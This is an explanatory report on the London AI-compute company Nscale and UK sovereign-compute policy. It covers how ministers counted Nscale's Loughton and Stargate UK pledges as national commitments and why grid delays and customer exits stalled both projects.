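# Nscale in UK sovereign-compute policy and the AI Opportunities Action Plan

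## What the government asked for, and what Nscale is

Nscale is a London-based company, in existence only since May 2024, that builds data centres and rents out the specialised chips that run artificial intelligence (AI). From January 2025 British ministers presented it as a home-grown supplier of "sovereign" computing power. In September 2025 it became the British partner in two large projects, one with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and one with Microsoft. OpenAI has since paused its project. The Telegraph has reported that Microsoft has pulled out of the other, a data centre at Loughton in Essex (cited in Dina, 2026, *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale's UK data centre before IPO*).

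How much Britain lost from this depends on what kind of computing power the government had asked for. Official documents from 2025 used "sovereign" in two senses, and Nscale's British sites fit only the looser one.

### Compute, and why a state might want it at home

"Compute" is the industry's word for processing power. AI developers use it to train a model, which means adjusting the model against huge quantities of data, and then to run the finished model each time somebody asks it a question, which is called inference. Both jobs run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed mainly by the American company Nvidia and installed by the thousand in data centres. Data centres use so much electricity that the industry measures their size by power supply, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts).

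The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) makes the case that British policy rests on for having GPUs in the country, even though a British firm can rent them abroad over the internet. The technology investor Matt Clifford wrote it at the request of Peter Kyle, then the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. Clifford's economic reasons were that data centres bring investment and jobs, new businesses grow up around them, and powerful machines attract researchers and founders. He also expected computing to improve enormously over the next decade and wanted the "learning by doing" to happen in Britain. His other reasons had to do with control. A government may want to put a large block of compute behind a research project that no company would fund, or to keep critical services running when the chip market is disrupted.

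The chips only need to be in Britain to bring jobs and investment, whoever owns them, but control requires someone in government to have the authority to decide who uses them.

### The Action Plan's three kinds of compute

Clifford built that difference into his definitions. He divided the compute that Britain should secure into three parts:

- Sovereign AI compute is "owned and/or allocated by the public sector". Its purpose is to let the state direct capacity to national priorities quickly and independently.
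- Domestic compute is "based within the UK but privately owned and operated". Its purpose is economic: growth, jobs and what Clifford called economic security.
- International compute is "accessed via reciprocal agreements and partnerships with like-minded partners". It gives British researchers machines of kinds that the country lacks.

He did not specify the proportions, but he expected sovereign compute to be "almost certainly" the smallest part. He wrote that Britain need not own or operate all the compute it uses, and he wanted the government to attract private and foreign capital for the domestic part.

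Because the definition of sovereign compute includes "and/or", the state does not have to own a machine for it to count. If a department rents chips from a private company and decides which researchers get them, that capacity is sovereign in Clifford's sense for as long as the contract runs. A privately owned data centre whose owner chooses the customers counts as domestic compute.

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, endorsed the Plan when it was published on 13 January 2025 and promised to take forward its 50 recommendations. The detailed reply, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), accepted all six recommendations on compute. It only partly agreed with Clifford on a media data set for training AI and on visas for graduates, and it answered a proposal on copyright with a consultation. At this stage the government still used "sovereign compute" as Clifford did, to mean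 the public machines, and described the £25 billion of private data centre investment announced since July 2024 as something that "complements" them.

### Two targets

The policy produced two numbers for 2030, which are easy to run together because both concern AI compute.

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the publicly funded supercomputers and cloud capacity that the government allocates to researchers, start-ups and public bodies. In early 2025 it consisted mainly of two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Clifford recommended expanding it at least twentyfold by 2030, which he thought would allow it to train several AI models a year. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published that July, set a target of 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030, up from 21 in 2025. An exaFLOP here is a quintillion (10¹⁸) calculations per second. The government put more than £1 billion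 towards the expansion, with annual spending due to pass £300 million in 2029.

The other number covers the whole country. In the Roadmap the government forecast that Britain would need at least 6 GW of AI-capable data centre capacity by 2030, three times the data centre capacity then available. This is a forecast of need, although people usually call it a target and the government did plan a group of large sites to meet it. The implied 2025 figure of about 2 GW covers data centres in general, and the Roadmap describes most existing British facilities as built for ordinary business computing, without the density that AI work requires. AI-capable capacity would therefore probably have to grow a good deal more than threefold.

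ExaFLOPS can't be simply converted to gigawatts, because newer chips do more calculations for the same electricity. The targets differ in who has to deliver them. The AIRR has a public budget and a department answerable for it. For the 6 GW, the government relied on companies, expecting private infrastructure to supply the vast majority of national capacity and public machines "only a small share". The government itself would mainly ease planning and power supply in designated AI Growth Zones.

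### What the Roadmap did to the word "sovereign"

Six months after the Plan, the government's Roadmap defined sovereignty more broadly, as "the ability to act independently and effectively where it matters most". The government said it did not equate sovereignty with isolation or self-sufficiency. Its examples were steering compute towards national priorities, keeping sensitive data safe, and serving researchers and public bodies on terms that Britain sets.

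So far this is close to Clifford, but the next sentence differs. The government said that sovereignty in practice means ensuring that programmes "like" the AIRR and the AI Growth Zones produce capacity on British soil that is "strategically aligned with our national goals", rather than capacity that Britain rents from other countries. The Plan had classed the AIRR as sovereign compute and the Growth Zones as a way to increase *domestic* compute, but the Roadmap presented both as routes to sovereign compute. Its practical test no longer included public ownership and public allocation, which had defined sovereign compute.

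There is a reasonable case for the change. Britain cannot make the leading AI chips, and a government that insisted on owning everything would have very little. Computing capacity in Britain is physically within reach of British law, is less exposed to disruption abroad, and allows sensitive data to stay in the country. The government also argued that it would insulate parts of the economy from global shocks.

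But a location test measures economic benefits much better than it measures control. If a foreign company fills a data centre in Essex with its own work, the government has no more say over those chips than over chips in Texas, unless it legislates or uses emergency powers. The term "strategically aligned" might have closed this gap if the government had specified what alignment requires, such as a reserved share for public use or priority access in a crisis, but the Roadmap contains no such criteria. Because the Roadmap treats building AI data centres in Britain as a national goal in itself, almost any of them would seem to qualify as strategically aligned.

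### Loughton under both definitions

Nscale announced in January 2025 that it had bought land in Loughton, Essex, its first in Britain. Computer Weekly's *Nscale explained* reports that the company planned 50 MW of capacity there, with room to grow to 90 MW, and expected to open by late 2026. Even at 90 MW, Loughton would have supplied 1.5 per cent of the 6 GW. Microsoft was to be the anchor tenant, according to DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*. An anchor tenant is the large customer whose contract makes it possible to finance a data centre.

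Under the Plan's definitions, Loughton is clearly domestic compute. Private companies would have owned and run the site, Microsoft would have decided how to use the capacity it rented, and the public sector would have had no role. If chips had run short and a minister had wanted some for the health service, the minister would have had to ask Microsoft, like any other customer.

The same building does much better under the Roadmap's practical test, because it is in Britain and serves the goal of having more AI infrastructure there. One could object that the test concerns what public programmes produce, and that Nscale bought Loughton before the government had set up any Growth Zones, but the word "like" in the test leaves room for it. Loughton does worse against the preceding, more demanding sentence about the ability to act independently, because nothing in the project gave the state that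 ability. The site can therefore count towards sovereignty under the Roadmap if one reads the practical test generously and on its own.

Making part of Loughton sovereign in the strict sense would have taken fairly little. If the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had rented a tenth of the chips for the AIRR and shared them out among researchers, that tenth would have met Clifford's definition. The Roadmap provides for such deals, with plans to buy cloud capacity for the AIRR and to look for private partners who might build and operate its machines. A private company like Nscale could therefore supply sovereign compute, but it would need a public contract, which Loughton lacks.

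It also doesn't help that Nscale is British, because neither definition mentions the owner's nationality. A data centre on the same plot that Microsoft owned outright would be classified the same way. Nationality matters in a different part of the Plan, where Clifford urged the government to cultivate "national champions" at critical layers of the AI industry, so that Britain would share in the profits and have some influence over the technology. For that recommendation, it matters what sort of company Nscale is.

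### Where Nscale came from and what it sells

Nscale grew out of bitcoin mining, which, like AI computing, involves running halls full of chips on cheap electricity. Its chief executive, Josh Payne, had founded Arkon Energy with Nathan Townsend, and Arkon ran mining and data centre sites in Ohio and Norway. In December 2023 Payne announced that Arkon had raised $110 million, partly to triple its American capacity and partly to start an AI cloud service from its Norwegian site. Arkon then tried to join the Amsterdam stock exchange by merging with a listed shell company, but the talks, which began in February 2024, had collapsed by November. Computer Weekly reported that Arkon spun out Nscale between those dates. Payne and his colleagues incorporated Nscale in Britain on 29 May 2024.

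In May 2026 a new English holding company, Nscale Limited, became the parent of both the original Nscale business and Arkon Energy Pty Ltd, the Australian company it came from. Rijo (2026) reports this in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*, citing the prospectus for a planned New York listing.

Nscale rents out GPUs. It finds land and power, signs up a customer, borrows to build and to buy chips, and earns its money back from the rent. The industry calls such firms neoclouds to distinguish them from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose older cloud businesses offer far more than access to AI chips. Nscale prefers "hyperscaler", the usual word for those giants, but its Washington lobbyists described it as a "Neocloud company" in FGS Global's *Lobbying Registration* (2026). Its largest customers are Microsoft and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Both are far bigger than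 Nscale, and Microsoft also competes with it.

The company has also described itself as the UK's "only full stack sovereign AI infrastructure provider". "Full stack" means it offers everything from the building to the software. "Sovereign" is harder to justify. Clifford's definition would require the public sector to own or allocate the capacity. If the word means only that the capacity is in the UK, the claim was premature, because in the autumn of 2025 Nscale's flagship data centre was at Glomfjord in Norway and the Loughton one was still a plan.

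### How British it is

Most of Nscale's money came from abroad. When the company raised $1.1 billion in September 2025, the investors that Nscale (2025) named were mostly American, among them Dell, Fidelity and Nvidia. The Norwegian industrial group Aker led the round, putting in $285 million in cash and land for a 9.3 per cent stake, according to Bloomberg's *UK's Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). In March 2026 Aker (2026) announced that it was investing more cash and exchanging its share of the two companies' joint venture for shares in Nscale. By July an Aker subsidiary held 22.68 per cent, as FGS Global had to disclose under American lobbying law. Nvidia, which supplies the chips, is to hold a special class of non-voting shares.

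The board has changed a good deal since 2025, though Payne and two other directors stayed on. In the autumn of 2025 Computer Weekly counted seven directors, four living in the United States, two in Britain and one in Australia. The official register, Companies House's *Nscale Global Holdings Limited*, shows that Townsend left in October 2025 as Øyvind Eriksen, Aker's chief executive, joined. In February 2026 three more directors left and three joined: Sheryl Sandberg, formerly of Meta; Susan Decker; and Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who later worked for Meta too.

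Most of Nscale's building work is also outside the UK. Besides Glomfjord, it is developing a larger Norwegian site at Narvik. Nscale (2026) announced $790 million of bank finance for that site in May. In August it closed loans of about $3 billion for sites in Texas and North Carolina. It has also bought a project in West Virginia, where it plans an initial 2 GW by 2028, more than twenty times Loughton's maximum capacity. In the announcement of that purchase, Payne said "Nscale is a global company" and that AI infrastructure has to go where the demand is.

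Only Nscale's legal status and headquarters are still British. The parent company is incorporated in England and Wales and intends to become a public limited company, and its head office is in Mayfair. This has some value to a government because the company is subject to British company law, and senior jobs and perhaps some of the profits may stay in London. But it gives ministers no claim on the chips. Computer Weekly was sceptical when the government called Nscale "home-grown", pointing out that Arkon had begun in Australia and that an Australian trade site had mistaken the new company for a Norwegian one in a 2024 profile.

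## How Nscale's pledges became national commitments

Ministers counted Nscale's spending plans towards a national total from the day they published the Action Plan. The figures were the company's own statements of what it hoped to do, and they usually sounded firmer when ministers repeated them.

### The January 2025 pledge

On 13 January 2025, Nscale (2025) announced "plans to invest $2.5 billion", or about £2 billion, in British data centres over three years. The first would be in Loughton, and Nscale thought the site could hold up to 45,000 of Nvidia's latest GPUs. It also planned to start building several smaller, modular data centres in Britain before the end of 2025.

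Nscale's latest funding round had raised $155 million, about a sixteenth of what it was promising to spend. That gap is not necessarily a problem for a firm that builds mostly with borrowed money, but Nscale did not name a customer whose contract it could borrow against.

The government announced the same investment that day in its press release for the Action Plan, *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025). It correctly said that Nscale "has announced a $2.5 billion investment", but added that the company had "signed a contract to build the largest UK sovereign AI data centre" at Loughton by 2026. Nscale had mentioned buying a site but no contract to build on it. Since buying land also involves a contract, an official may have confused the two. The difference matters because the owner of a plot can leave it empty, whereas a signed building contract would mean that a contractor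 had agreed to do the work.

The word "sovereign" did not fit either, because Loughton did not meet the Action Plan's own definition. Nscale used the word to describe where data is kept. Its chief commercial officer, Karl Havard, promised a cloud in which "sensitive data stays within the country's borders", although elsewhere in the announcement the company promised only to keep data within Europe. So when the government launched the Plan, it used Nscale's sense of the word rather than the Plan's.

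The government then added Nscale's plans to those of two other firms. Vantage Data Centres planned to invest over £12 billion, and Kyndryl, an IT services company, planned up to 1,000 jobs in Liverpool but gave no investment figure. In the summary at the top of its press release, the government described Vantage's £12 billion and Nscale's £2 billion as £14 billion that private firms had "committed". Its total of 13,250 jobs combined Vantage's 11,500, Kyndryl's 1,000 and the 750 that Nscale had forecast for Loughton, 500 of which would last only during construction.

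The plans of three companies had become commitments within a single press release. The government added the £14 billion to £25 billion from earlier announcements, for a total of £39 billion after six months in office.

### How ministers described Nscale

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said in Nscale's January announcement that the investment "shows real confidence in our blueprint" and that Britain was "the perfect home from home". The government's own press release described Nscale as "one of the UK's leading AI companies", although the company was less than eight months old and had no data centre in the country.

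In June, at the industry conference London Tech Week, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared on stage with Starmer and announced a UK Sovereign AI Industry Forum. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Unveils New UK Partnerships at London Tech Week* describes it as a coalition of British businesses for advancing sovereign AI infrastructure. Hills, in *'AI Maker, Not an AI Taker'*, a post on Nvidia's blog, listed Babcock, BAE Systems, Barclays, BT and National Grid among the founders. These are mostly large potential users of AI, brought together by Nvidia, which sells the chips. Nscale featured in that week's news as a buyer. Nvidia committed to supply it with 10,000 Blackwell GPUs, and another neocloud, Nebius, with 4,000.

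The following month Nscale welcomed the government's Compute Roadmap, which had loosened the official meaning of sovereignty. In Havard's *UK Government sets the pace on compute*, a post on the company's website, Payne said he was "delighted that the Government recognises the importance of sovereign capability" and called Nscale the country's only full-stack sovereign provider.

By September the government usually called the company "British firm Nscale". The phrase appears in the main press release on the American technology agreement and in *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs*, which announced a new AI Growth Zone with "up to £30 billion" of private investment. In a quotation for Nscale's own September announcement, Starmer said he wanted Britain to be known for "harnessing homegrown talent and building sovereign capability". Payne told the government's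 press office that his company showed how Britain could be "makers, not takers" of AI, a version of the slogan Starmer had used in June.

Trading quotations like this helped both sides. Nscale, a young company looking for lenders and customers, could show them the Prime Minister's support, and the government could show voters a British company in an industry that American companies dominate. The quotations were not evidence that anyone in government had looked at the projects.

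### What the government signed with OpenAI

On 21 July 2025 Kyle and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed a memorandum of understanding (OpenAI, 2025). *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) covers infrastructure, the use of AI in public services and the exchange of technical information on risks. On infrastructure, OpenAI agreed to work with DSIT "to identify potential routes" to the Action Plan's priorities, which "may include exploring OpenAI's participation in AI Growth Zones". The memorandum specifies no site, number of chips or sum of money, and does not mention Nscale. Its last paragraph describes it as voluntary and not legally binding.

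Governments can properly sign a memorandum like this to start discussions, and DSIT remained free to decide on later purchases. But in September OpenAI announced Stargate UK, its plan with Nvidia and Nscale to run OpenAI's models on chips in Britain, and presented the project as following from the memorandum, so a reader could easily have supposed that the government had made a commitment.

### The Technology Prosperity Deal and the £31 billion

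The agreement between the two governments was just as loose. American and British representatives signed the Technology Prosperity Deal at Chequers, the Prime Minister's country house, on 18 September 2025, during Donald Trump's state visit. The full text, in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom, covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technologies, mostly by listing what the two governments "intend" to do. It creates no legal obligations, and "Nothing in this MOU commits the participants to the expenditure of funds."

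The agreement did not name any company, and it did not cover Loughton or Stargate UK. The two governments said they intended to collaborate on building AI infrastructure, but the only computing facilities they named were public ones, the AIRR and its American counterpart, which they might use for joint research. That research, had it gone ahead, would have involved sovereign compute in the Action Plan's strict sense.

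The companies had made their announcements two days earlier, on 16 September, and the government gathered them into a press release, *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*. There it said that the deal was "already bearing fruit", although nobody had yet signed it, and that investments and partnerships worth £31 billion "have been injected into the UK today". The money had not been injected that day. Microsoft's £22 billion was to be spread over four years and included the running costs of its British operations as well as new infrastructure, and Google's £5 billion was a two-year programme.

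The amounts itemised in the press release add up to about £31.4 billion, with no separate sum for Nscale, OpenAI or Nvidia. Nscale's contribution that day was expressed in chips rather than money. The government said the £31 billion built on £44 billion of AI and technology investment since it took office, and that earlier total probably already included Nscale's $2.5 billion. The government gave no breakdown of the £44 billion, but the January count of £39 billion had included the $2.5 billion.

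The distinction between the Deal and the investments was soon lost. Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025) put a price on an agreement that commits no money; the $40 billion is presumably the companies' £31 billion in dollars. The UK government (2025) encouraged the confusion on 11 December, when a press release about a partnership with Google DeepMind said that the pact had "helped secure" more than £24.25 billion of private investment in November alone. The release gave this as over £816 million a day, or £516,000 a minute, but £816 million a day is about £567,000 a minute.

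### The suspension of the Deal

Five days later the United States suspended the Deal. The text had made this easy because the Deal was to take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, the broader trade agreement the two countries had reached in May 2025. On 16 December Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Britain must make "substantial progress" in the trade talks before work could resume. Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) reports his condition and the British government's reply that it looked forward to resuming "as quickly as possible". Kyle, by then Business and Trade Secretary, had been in Washington for trade talks the week before.

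The American complaints, which Reuters reported were about Britain's food standards and its regulation of digital companies, had little to do with computing. The Deal had never bound Microsoft or OpenAI, so its suspension did not release them from any commitments. If the suspension harmed the British data centre projects, it did so indirectly, by making Britain look like a less stable place to invest.

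Talks have partly restarted. In February 2026 Angela Christy of Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that officials had begun discussing civil nuclear technology and a joint summit on fusion; Reuters could not confirm the report. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that by late October the two sides were still stuck on online safety rules and on Britain's Digital Services Tax, a 2 per cent levy on large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces. Andy Burnham, who has replaced Starmer as prime minister, has said he is willing to discuss the tax, and campaigners fear he will give it up in exchange for the Deal. That would be a real concession for a non-binding document whose text never included the £31 billion that voters associate with it.

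### The 58,640 GPUs

In September, Nscale (2025) announced an "overall commitment of up to 58,640" Nvidia GPUs in Britain. This figure is the clearest example of hoped-for capacity being mistaken for actual capacity. It combines three arrangements, and the table splits the OpenAI arrangement into two rows because its first phase and possible later growth differed so much in size and certainty.

| Part of the total | GPUs | Wording in Nscale's announcement | Date |
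|---|---|---|---|
| Loughton, for Microsoft | 23,040 | The companies "have entered a commitment" | Delivery in the first quarter of 2027 |
| Stargate UK, at first | Up to 8,000 | OpenAI "will explore offtake" | First quarter of 2026 |
| Stargate UK, later | Up to 23,000 more | "Potential to scale" to 31,000 | "Over time" |
| Nvidia's DGX Cloud | 4,600 | Nscale "will also deploy" them with Nvidia | None |

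Microsoft's part was the firmest, with a named site, an exact number of a particular chip, a delivery date and a clear use, which was to run Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. But the companies did not publish the terms, so outsiders could not tell what would allow Microsoft to leave. DCD reported in October 2026 that it had left. The timetable had also already slipped. In January Nscale had expected Loughton to be running by the end of 2026, but now the chips were not due until 2027.

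The Nvidia part is harder to judge. DGX Cloud is Nvidia's own cloud service, and some of the 4,600 chips were for a marketplace where developers can rent GPUs from various suppliers. Nscale said without qualification that it would deploy the chips, but it gave no site or date. It also did not make clear whether these or any of the other chips were among the 10,000 Nvidia had promised it in June, so adding up the year's announcements might count some chips twice.

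Stargate UK accounted for 31,000 chips, or 53 per cent of the total, but rested on a much weaker commitment. Offtake is a customer's agreement to rent the capacity a data centre will produce, so a company that "will explore offtake" is thinking about becoming a customer. OpenAI used the same words in its own announcement, *Introducing Stargate UK*, and neither company gave a date for the growth from 8,000 to 31,000 chips. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, reported that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before announcing the project. OpenAI later put the whole plan on hold, as Tom Quinn reported for the technology news site Digit.

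Nscale's total falls to 27,640 GPUs if those that depended on OpenAI are left out. In its September press release, the government rounded up Nscale's full figure, giving it as "up to 60,000", and counted it as half of the 120,000 GPUs that Nvidia and its partners would install across Britain. The press release said Nscale would "partner with OpenAI to deliver" the project, but did not mention that OpenAI was only exploring it.

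Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at DSIT, then dropped most of the remaining qualifications. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government signs US partnership to deliver Europe's largest AI factory*, he said that OpenAI would deploy 8,000 GPUs in the first phase and that Nvidia had committed to supply all 120,000 within 12 months. The 12-month claim conflicted with the companies' own timetables. Nscale's chips for Loughton, nearly a fifth of the 120,000, were more than 15 months away, and NVIDIA (2025) had given the end of 2026 as the date for its partners' new data centres. The article also gave Stargate UK a projected size of 60,000 GPUs, which was Nscale's rounded total for the whole country, though it is unclear whether the minister or the article introduced that figure.

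Narayan told founders of AI companies that "Britain now has a scale of compute availability" that should give them the confidence to build there. The compute providers had announced plans to install the chips, but founders could not yet rent any of them.

### Who was checking

In March 2026 the Guardian published an investigation into the government's AI investment announcements, some of which it called "phantom investments". According to the trade publication Capacity, DSIT rejected the criticism and said the AI sector had "attracted more than £100bn in private investment since the government took office". But the department acknowledged that no contract was in place for Nscale's $2.5 billion investment, although it had announced in January 2025 that the company had signed one. It also said it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments".

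DSIT's reply relied on the kind of figure that the Guardian was questioning. If officials add up what companies say they will spend without checking what they later spend, the total measures announcements. It may still indicate investor interest, and some of the money has certainly paid for buildings. But "attracted" suggests that the money has arrived, and a department that does not audit the pledges will struggle to know how much of it has.

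DSIT can defend announcing the $2.5 billion on Nscale's word, because the company had described it as a plan. The money was private, the department has no general right to inspect a company's accounts, and governments of all parties have long announced foreign and domestic investments on the investors' word. A full audit of every pledge would be expensive and might deter companies from making pledges. But this defence doesn't cover the signed contract, which appeared in the government's press release and not in Nscale's. Officials could have asked to see the contract before publication.

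The department told Members of Parliament less than it had told the Guardian. One MP asked in a written question what due diligence the department had done before announcing the $2.5 billion. Narayan's answer of 27 March, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Nscale* (2026), was that delivery and commercial plans for a private project "are for the lead private sector investor to confirm", although the question was about the department's own conduct rather than Nscale's plans. Parallel Parliament also records that he gave the same answer, word for word, three days later when asked whether anyone had signed a formal contract with Nscale to build Loughton.

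Narayan did not apply this rule to every company. On the same day, when asked about the American neocloud CoreWeave, he gave the size and locations of its British investments, according to Parallel Parliament's *CoreWeave* (2026). In April he was asked whether Nscale would still invest in the North East AI Growth Zone, where the government had expected some of the first Stargate UK chips to go. Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026) records his reply that discussions with individual companies were "commercially sensitive". The government had published Nscale's plans for the zone in a press release seven months earlier.

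Nscale has not withdrawn its Loughton pledge. After Microsoft left, Nscale said it remained committed to the site (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*).

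## Why Loughton and Stargate UK stalled

Before a data centre can run, its developer needs land, planning permission, a grid connection, chips and a paying customer. These depend on one another. Lenders want a signed customer contract before they finance the building, and customers want a date for the grid connection before they sign. Developers therefore pursue all five at once and usually announce a project long before they have them all.

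| What the project needed | Loughton | Stargate UK at Cobalt Park |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Nscale said in January 2025 that it had bought the site | An existing data centre park |
| Planning permission | Nscale applied in February 2026; outcome unclear | No application by April 2026 |
| Grid connection | Due by the end of 2026, now not before the 2030s | About 35 MW of data centre capacity already there; Stargate's share unclear |
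| Chips | 23,040, due in early 2027 | Up to 8,000, due by March 2026 |
| Customer | Microsoft, until October 2026 | OpenAI, which had only agreed to "explore" renting |

Chips were probably the easiest requirement to meet, since Nvidia had promised to supply them and had invested in Nscale. Loughton had a customer but no electricity. At Cobalt Park, near Newcastle, the customer had apparently never committed.

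### Loughton's missed dates

By September 2025 the plan to open Loughton in late 2026 had already slipped, because Microsoft's chips were not due until early 2027.

Nscale applied for planning permission in February 2026, thirteen months after announcing the project. English councils must now give "substantial weight" to the national need for data centres, according to the House of Commons Library's *Data centres* (2026), so the application had a reasonable chance. It is unclear whether the council has decided.

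Stan recounts that the Guardian's investigation, published in March, found a scaffolding yard on the site and no evidence of construction. It is also unclear who owns the land. Nscale had announced the purchase more than a year earlier, but the yard could mean that a tenant had yet to leave or that the sale had not gone through. The official land register would show who owns the site.

Yet when Nscale announced Clegg and Sandberg's appointment to its board that month, it was still expected to open Loughton in 2026, Ingham reports. To do so, it would have had to clear the yard, put up the building and fit it out in about nine months, and the chips were not due until the following year.

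Loughton was supposed to get its electricity by the end of 2026. In July, The Next Web reported that the grid could not connect the site in time for the planned opening. By late September the wait had grown to years, according to Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026). Euronews also reported that Loughton, running continuously at its full 90 MW, would use as much electricity in a year as about 315,000 typical British homes.

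On 18 October the Telegraph reported, followed by the BBC, that Microsoft had pulled out of Loughton, where it had said it would fund a supercomputer. Microsoft declined to comment. Nscale called the problem an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue" and said it was exploring other, unspecified power sources for Loughton as well as other sites in the UK. *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (Collins, 2026) points out that Loughton had lost its only publicly announced customer.

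### How much the grid explains

Collins's headline attributes Microsoft's exit to concerns about power. Neither the Telegraph nor Microsoft has given a reason, so this is an inference, but a good one. Microsoft had included the Loughton supercomputer in a British investment programme that runs from 2025 to 2028, and a site with no power until the 2030s falls outside it. Nvidia also releases a new generation of chips roughly every year, so GPUs chosen for early 2027 would be badly outdated by the time anyone could switch them on.

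Microsoft does not seem to have lost confidence in Nscale itself. Ingham reports that the two companies are still working together in Norway, Portugal and the United States, and that Nscale has disclosed agreements with Microsoft worth $44 billion, running until 2033. This is less comforting for British policymakers than for Nscale's investors, because the computing will happen in other countries.

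Grid delays explain only part of why Loughton stalled. Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays* (2026) quotes The Next Web, which wrote in July, "Nscale's problem is not really Nscale's. It is Britain's." That is a fair account of why Loughton cannot open before the 2030s. But the site would have been late even if the connection had arrived on time, because in March, when Nscale still expected electricity by the end of the year, there was no building to connect.

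Nscale has also missed deadlines that did not depend on the British grid. Dina, citing Bloomberg, reports that the company's flagship Norwegian site is six months behind schedule, with 6.4 MW of a planned 30 MW running.

### The queue for electricity

A developer who wants a large electricity supply applies to a network company, which offers a connection and reserves capacity if the developer accepts. The law firm Forsters notes in *A price for holding power?* that access to power is often among a data centre project's most valuable assets. Even a developer who may never build can therefore benefit from a reservation, because they can hope to sell the site at a profit. Developers further back in the queue cannot use the capacity while it is reserved.

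The queue grew from 41 GW of contracted demand offers in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to Ofgem, the energy regulator. Great Britain's peak electricity demand is a little under 50 GW. Forsters reports Ofgem's estimate of the data centres' share as about 73 GW, while Ingham reports it as at least 80 GW. Even the lower figure is about twelve times the 6 GW that the government thinks the country will need by 2030, so developers probably don't plan to build all of it by then, since they would have little hope of finding enough customers.

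Pinsent Masons, another law firm, says Ofgem counted 315 data centre projects. That works out at an average of more than 230 MW each. Loughton, initially 50 MW, is small by comparison.

On 29 July 2026 Ofgem proposed two remedies in its consultation *Curate* (2026). One is a commitment fee of between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt. Developers would pay it when they accept a connection offer, get it back once the site receives power, and lose it if they leave the queue early. The fee would apply to data centres of 40 MW or more, according to A&O Shearman's *Connecting data centres to the power grid*, so a project like Loughton would have to pay it.

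For 50 MW the fee is between £11.9 million and £35.6 million. Ofgem puts it at roughly 2.5 to 7.5 per cent of average project costs, which implies a typical cost of £9.5 million per megawatt, or £475 million for a site of Loughton's size. Nscale's budget was about £2 billion, presumably because it included the chips, and even the highest fee is under 2 per cent of that. The fee might deter someone who only trades land and grid contracts, but it would not deter a company with a tenant and a loan.

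The other remedy is a set of milestones that would require developers to demonstrate financial capability, commercial maturity and procurement activity to keep their places in the queue, as Charles Russell Speechlys' *Ofgem proposes to increase costs and tighten grid connection procedures* explains. Pinsent Masons' lawyers think the proposals matter to existing projects as well as future ones. A year ago Nscale could have pointed to Microsoft as proof of Loughton's commercial maturity. If the lawyers are right, it would now have to find another tenant while being unable to offer power this decade, and without one Loughton might lose its place.

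That would be harsh on Nscale, but it is roughly what the milestones are for, because the queue will not get shorter if the regulator lets every developer with a plausible excuse keep its place.

It is unclear whether these reforms would have saved Loughton had they come earlier. If other developers are holding capacity around London that they will never use, removing them from the queue would help. If the area lacks substations and cables, someone still has to build them, and a shorter queue would only help the network companies decide where. Nscale's phrase "London-wide grid issue" could describe either problem. In any case, Ofgem's consultation closed on 16 September 2026, about a month before the news of Microsoft's exit.

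### Could the Data Centre Covenant rescue it?

The government published its own remedy, the Data Centre Covenant, in October 2026, the same month Microsoft's exit became public. The Commons Library describes it as a voluntary scheme introduced amid growing local opposition to data centres. Developers who sign up must meet "strict tests" of their benefit to the local community, including high environmental standards and investment in skills.

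In return, the government will help "strategic" data centres that pass the tests connect to the grid sooner. Those it considers "exceptionally strategic" will be able to run on their own generators, such as gas turbines, while they wait for a connection. Both would benefit Nscale, particularly the second, since the company is already looking for other sources of power.

Loughton has some claim to be strategic. The government announced it in January 2025 as the country's largest sovereign AI data centre, so it would be odd for officials now to decide that it has no national importance. Nscale could also fairly argue that 50 MW is a modest request.

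Loughton's modest size also counts against it. AI Growth Zones, which the government already prioritises for grid connections, can support more than 500 MW, while Loughton would reach 90 MW at most. The site has no public user and no announced private one. If "strategic" depends on what the computing is for, Nscale would have little evidence to offer until it finds a tenant. A contract to supply the AIRR would strengthen the case considerably, because the government could then point to researchers who needed the machines.

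Loughton seems unlikely to count as "exceptionally strategic" unless officials apply the phrase generously. Using gas turbines there also raises a practical problem, because they make most sense as a stopgap for a year or two and Nscale would need them until some time in the 2030s. Nscale would have to persuade neighbours to accept a small gas-fired power station for several years, under a scheme meant to reassure communities about data centres. Batteries wouldn't solve the problem either, because they only store electricity from other sources.

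So faster connection is possible but would probably require a new customer first, and on-site generation under the Covenant is unlikely.

### Stargate UK and Cobalt Park

Stargate UK did not get far enough for grid constraints to stop it. OpenAI had said that it would occupy several sites, but the companies named only Cobalt Park in North Tyneside, part of the North East AI Growth Zone. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* reports that the park had about 35 MW of data centre capacity, with no planning application lodged and no construction under way to add more.

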